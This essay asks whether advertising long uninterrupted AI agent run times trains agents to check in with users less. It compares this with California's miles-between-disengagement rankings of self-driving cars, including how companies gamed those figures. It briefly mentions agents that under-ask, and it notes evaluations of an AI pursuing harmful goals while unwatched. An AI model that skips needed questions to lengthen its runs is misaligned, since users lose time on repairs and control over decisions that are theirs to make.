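One obvious reason to test agents without human involvement is the labor it saves. METR's January 2026 suite takes 1,368 runs per model, six on each of 228 tasks. If every run needed only 10 minutes of a person's attention, testing each model would take 228 hours of human work. METR also paid people to do tasks when it built the suite, but it can reuse their completion times for every new model.

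Tests without people are also easier to repeat. Two testers may answer the same question differently, and someone who has already seen a task will give better guidance the next time, so a difference between two models could come from the testers. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal deals with this partly through randomised trials, which would assign people to systems by chance, but a trial needs many participants to detect a small difference.

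Kulveit and colleagues accept most of this. They would keep cheap solo tests for screening every model, use simulated users to develop ways of working together, and save tests with real people for systems close to release. Simulated users matter most for training, because they can answer questions thousands of times a day, which makes it practical to reward an agent for asking. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that current simulations probably understate the tiredness, emotion and variety of real users. An agent trained with a simulated user that never loses patience could learn to ask far too much.

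Measuring unaided ability also helps in judging risk. If an AI system might pursue a harmful goal while nobody is watching, evaluators need to know how much it could accomplish alone, and help from a tester would make that harder to see. Kinniment and colleagues present METR's latest tests as evidence about how far AI could speed up its own development. Faster development could leave people less time to find and fix safety problems.

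Testing a model alone understates other risks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a test of a human-AI team, and that looking at the model alone would greatly underestimate the danger. Research speed also depends on people and AI working together. The Rundown AI reports that METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and found its models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although this was not a controlled experiment. That assistance went to Anthropic's researchers, who were directing agents.

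Kwa acknowledged in January that METR would still need to know how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them and checking their work to estimate from a time horizon how much faster research would go. Kwa suggested getting this data from screen recordings or coding tool logs. Such records could also show how often agents ask questions and how much time the answers save.

Researchers have reasons other than marketing to work on long tasks. Pachocki's example is a mathematical problem that takes a year. It is clear how to test for success at the end but not what to do on the first day, so a model has to learn to judge partial progress. Pachocki also expects models to manage longer tasks as ordinary training on text makes them more consistent, even without much more reinforcement learning. On that account, run times would have grown even if nobody had made them a target.

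Companies also train agents to ask questions, as Anthropic does with Claude on ambiguous tasks. Without measurements over several releases, it is unclear whether this training outweighs the pressure not to ask that comes from environments where nobody answers.

### Publicity, saved labour or easy grading?

Published run times are one possible reason for agents to ask users for input less often. Two others could be that customers want to save labour and that developers find it easier to train agents on tasks a program can grade. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern.

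| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity about long runs | Check-ins fall most in models that companies advertise for long runs | An equal fall in models that companies never meant to advertise |
| Demand for saved labour | Needless questions disappear and useful ones remain | Useful questions disappear and users spend more time on repairs |
| Ease of grading | Check-ins fall most in work that programs can grade, such as coding | No change when developers add a simulated user to training |

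The available evidence favours the two explanations that don't depend on publicity. OpenAI trained even the internal model behind the Hugging Face incident to be persistent, although there was no launch to promote. In a survey of 101 people that OpenAI included in its November report, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. OpenAI's researchers know from daily use what the agents can do, so they probably didn't form that view from advertisements.

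It is also uncertain whether agents are asking fewer questions. Baumann and colleagues found a fairly stable rate of questions in Claude Code over months when companies were promoting long runs, which is evidence against a large recent effect. It doesn't rule out a smaller one, because users may have been giving the agent bigger and vaguer jobs. If those jobs left more details unspecified, a stable rate would mean the agent was asking about a smaller share of those details.

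A better test would give successive models the same jobs in the same harness, some with an important detail missing and some complete. Suppose there are 100 of each. The old model asks a question on 60 of the incomplete jobs and 20 of the complete ones, while the new model asks on 40 incomplete jobs and five complete ones. Both guess on the remaining incomplete jobs and are wrong half the time. If a question takes five minutes to answer and a wrong guess takes an hour to repair, users spend 1,600 minutes on answers and repairs with the old model and 2,025 with the new one, so asking fewer questions wastes about seven hours. If a repair takes only 15 minutes, the new model saves 25 minutes.

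OpenAI already has much of the data for a comparison based on real work, since it sorts its researchers' sessions by task length, success and intervention. It would need to separate answers to an agent's questions from unprompted corrections, and report both for each model. If questions fell and corrections rose after a new release, that would suggest the new model asks too rarely.

A developer could isolate the effect of grading by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and giving only one of them access to a simulated user. If the copy that trained alone later asked real users fewer useful questions, the lack of a simulated user in training would be the cause. Publicity couldn't explain the difference, because both copies would come from the same company at the same time.

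The effect of publicity would be easiest to see in internal records, such as those of training targets, the penalty for interrupting a user, and the reasons for approving a release. A target of fewer needless questions could reflect an effort to save customers' time. But if a rival announced a longer run and the company then set a training target of a certain number of hours without any questions, that would directly connect the advertised number to the training.

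## What happened when self-driving cars were ranked by miles between human interventions?

Self-driving cars are the closest documented precedent for judging a machine by how rarely people step in. In 2014 California began requiring companies that tested them on its public roads to report disengagements, which are times when the automated system switched off or a safety driver took over. Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. In April 2026, after years of complaints from companies and safety researchers, the state replaced the requirement.

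### The rule and the rankings

The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements in which the system detected a failure or the test driver had to take immediate manual control to keep the car operating safely. Each year, companies told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode. For every disengagement, they also reported the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who had initiated it.

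The reports covered only tests on California's public roads. They left out simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and services that already had a deployment permit, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

The trade publication The Robot Report, in *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*, and in its article on the previous year, listed these averages:

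| Miles per disengagement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (owned by Alphabet) | 5,596 | 11,017 | 13,219 |
| Cruise (backed by General Motors) | 1,254 | 5,205 | 12,221 |
| Baidu | 41 | 206 | 18,050 |

By 2020, Waymo had reached 29,945 miles and Cruise 28,520, as Crowe (2021) reported in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.

Baidu's first place in 2019 rested on very little driving. Pandaily's *Chinese Companies Among Best Performers in California DMV’s Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Reports* gives the numbers behind it: four cars, 108,300 miles and six disengagements. Three more disengagements would have cut the average to 12,033 miles and put Baidu behind both Waymo and Cruise. With a count as low as six, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles. Some Chinese media nevertheless treated the result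 as a triumph, according to the South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google’s Waymo in California’s self-driving report?*

Companies promoted the figures when they were good. In February 2019, Waymo (2019) announced that it had halved its disengagement rate and presented this as a sign that its cars were getting better at handling unusual situations. In the same post, it called disengagements in new territory "actually a good thing", because each one exposed a problem to solve. A year later, after Baidu had overtaken it in the ranking, Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do.

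### What each company counted

Companies had considerable freedom to interpret "safe operation." A driver who brakes for a cyclist may never learn whether the car would have stopped by itself. The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures that each company could decide what counted as a disengagement.

Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, reported 124 disengagements for 2016. It said its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode "many thousands" of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it did not count. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* compared Google's rate of one disengagement in about 5,000 miles with internal Uber figures that showed an intervention every 0.67 miles on one Arizona road. Some of that gap may reflect differences in what the two companies counted.

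In *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, explains that Waymo later simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and left out of its reports the cases that would have ended harmlessly. Templeton thought this was probably the right approach, since it let Waymo tell its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt. But the count then depends on which outcomes the company considers harmless. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, pointed out that a company could use such a filter to leave out a case in which the car would have missed a pedestrian by one inch. The driver would plainly have been right to step in.

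The written explanations could have helped outsiders judge such cases. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal (2020) that some of the companies' objections to the metric were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies were not explaining their disengagements adequately. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) later supported his criticism, finding distinct descriptions of disengagements in only 4% of the reports for 2022 and 2023.

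### Easy roads and better scores

Disengagements are more common on crowded city streets than on freeways, so a company could raise its average miles between disengagements by driving more on freeways. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars, said in TechNode's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* (2020) that to look better he would "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and test seriously somewhere else.

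Suppose Company A's cars need a takeover every 10,000 miles on freeways and every 500 miles in the city. Company B's cars go twice as far between takeovers, 20,000 miles on freeways and 1,000 in the city. Each company drives 200,000 miles a year.

| | Freeway miles | City miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 210 | 952 |
| Company A, second year | 180,000 | 20,000 | 58 | 3,448 |
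| Company B, second year | 20,000 | 180,000 | 181 | 1,105 |

Company A more than triples its score in the second year with the same software. It also ranks far above Company B, whose cars drive better on every road.

Cruise had reason to complain about the ranking, because it did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and others also drove in suburbs and on freeways. In January 2020, its co-founder and chief technology officer, Kyle Vogt, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt also argued that the metric pushed companies towards easier places to test. Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or out of caution when the car could have handled the situation.

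Cruise reported that its average distance between interventions rose from 7,635 miles in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* says the company attributed the increase to upgrades and changed testing procedures. The increase is hard to interpret because the public figures don't separate improvements in the cars from the effect of the new procedures, which might only mean that drivers were following different instructions.

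A falling score is just as ambiguous. Koopman noted that a company making good progress might see disengagements rise in the week it started testing in rain, or after it trained its drivers to be more careful. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles between disengagements in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and in 2026 the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited the drop as a reason to doubt a planned service using Nuro's technology. The drop could reflect worse software, harder roads or more cautious drivers.

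The DMV had warned against such comparisons since at least 2020, when a spokesman said companies were testing in different ways, places and conditions. The rankings continued anyway, probably because the public had no other standardised figures.

### Did the score make drivers hesitate?

Safety drivers are there to prevent crashes, so a score that made them reluctant to take over would be dangerous. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora and a former head of Google's self-driving project, told Claims Journal that if a company or the public judged a system by its disengagement rate, drivers would feel pressure when deciding whether to step in.

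Koopman imagined a test car approaching a red light late at night, with nobody else around. The driver knows the company wants good numbers and lets the car run the light. The company's score stays high, and its engineers may never hear about a serious fault. Templeton (2019), in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, similarly argued that the reports were pushing companies towards unsafe behaviour. Both thought the state should measure how safely companies ran their tests instead of how good their prototypes were.

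These are arguments about incentives. Urmson described what a driver might think, and Koopman did not accuse any company of deliberately behaving this way. Neither cited a real driver who had held back to protect a score.

The U.S. Department of Transportation found that people initiated an average of 86% of disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, in some cases out of extra caution. The reports include only actual takeovers, so they can't show how often drivers considered taking over but decided against it.

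Several companies could have tested whether public reporting discouraged drivers from taking over, because they drove in both California and Arizona, and Arizona had no disclosure requirement. If drivers using the same software on similar roads took over less readily in California, that would suggest it did. In a stronger test, reviewers would watch recordings from both states, without knowing which state each came from, and judge whether the driver should have stepped in.

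Waymo told its drivers to take over freely, and the company decided afterwards which takeovers counted. This should have reduced the pressure on drivers, but it meant that outsiders had to trust the company's simulations.

### What California asks for now

The DMV proposed new regulations in April 2025. Its revised draft, published that December, dropped the annual disengagement reports, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The department announced the final version on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

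In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers, accepting an argument companies had made in their comments. But the text of the old rule covered only failures and takeovers that safety required, so even the regulator did not describe disengagements consistently.

The *Order to Adopt* requires companies that test with a driver to report monthly on every takeover in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The DMV thus agreed with companies that caution shouldn't count against them, but they must report failures regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover.

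Companies must also report these:

- Miles driven in autonomous mode, with separate totals for tests with and without a driver.
- Driverless cars that become immobilised, including how long they were stopped and whether they blocked emergency vehicles.
- Hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
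- Collisions, using the same reports that companies send to the federal road safety regulator.

Police can also issue notices when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, and companies must pass these on to the DMV. The new monthly reports become mandatory 120 days after the regulations take effect, which means late August 2026 at the earliest.

The new rule should ease the pressure that worried Urmson, because a driver who takes over out of doubt no longer makes the company's figures worse. But a company could count selectively in a different way, by labeling a borderline system failure as a precaution and leaving it out. Hard braking is more difficult to relabel because it has a numerical threshold. Counting it also helps catch cases where a driver trusts the car for too long and it has to brake sharply. These measures could still all miss Koopman's example of a car running a red light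 at an empty intersection, unless a police officer saw it.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Miles between interventions and uninterrupted run time are both flawed measures because they count every human intervention against the product, whether it prevented a disaster or was unnecessary. Companies can also improve both figures by choosing easier work, such as freeway driving for cars or, for agents, jobs that raise few questions, like speeding up a program.

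California's data were still much better evidence than the run times of AI agents. Companies had to report a whole year of public-road testing in the state, including the bad days, whereas AI companies publish run times voluntarily and usually pick the best. Waymo's 2018 average of 11,017 miles came from about 115 disengagements. If these fell at random along the fleet's combined mileage, the longest gap between two of them would have been about 59,000 miles, more than five times the average. A company following the practice of AI agent announcements would have reported only the longest gap.

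Miles are also a better unit than hours, because driving slowly adds hours to a journey but not miles. A closer equivalent for agents would be the amount of work completed per intervention, across all the jobs users gave them. A useful report of a long run would disclose the human inputs and failed attempts, which are the kind of information California made car companies collect.

The people who intervene also face different pressures. Safety drivers are usually employees or contractors of the company whose score they affect. Most people who interrupt an agent are customers, who have no reason to tolerate a mistake to protect the seller's figures. If selling unattended work discourages check-ins, it is more likely to do so through the agent's design and training. Urmson's worry applies more directly to demonstrations supervised by a company's own staff, who may want the run to reach a record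 length.

A safety driver's takeover also differs from an agent's question. The driver takes over because the car may be about to do something dangerous, while an agent may stop because only its user knows which result they want. Under California's old rule, the system itself could end autonomous driving when it detected a failure. That is a little closer to an agent's check-in, but the system was handing over the driving, not asking for information so that it could continue.

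Remote assistance is a better match for an agent's request for help. When a car meets a situation it can't manage, a person elsewhere can give it information or advice while the automated system keeps control. Because autonomous mode stays on, this would not have counted as a disengagement under the old definition. The new monthly reports cover remote assistance only when a driverless car becomes immobilised. A car could therefore get help and drive on without lowering its company's score, whereas an agent that stops to ask a question ends its uninterrupted run.
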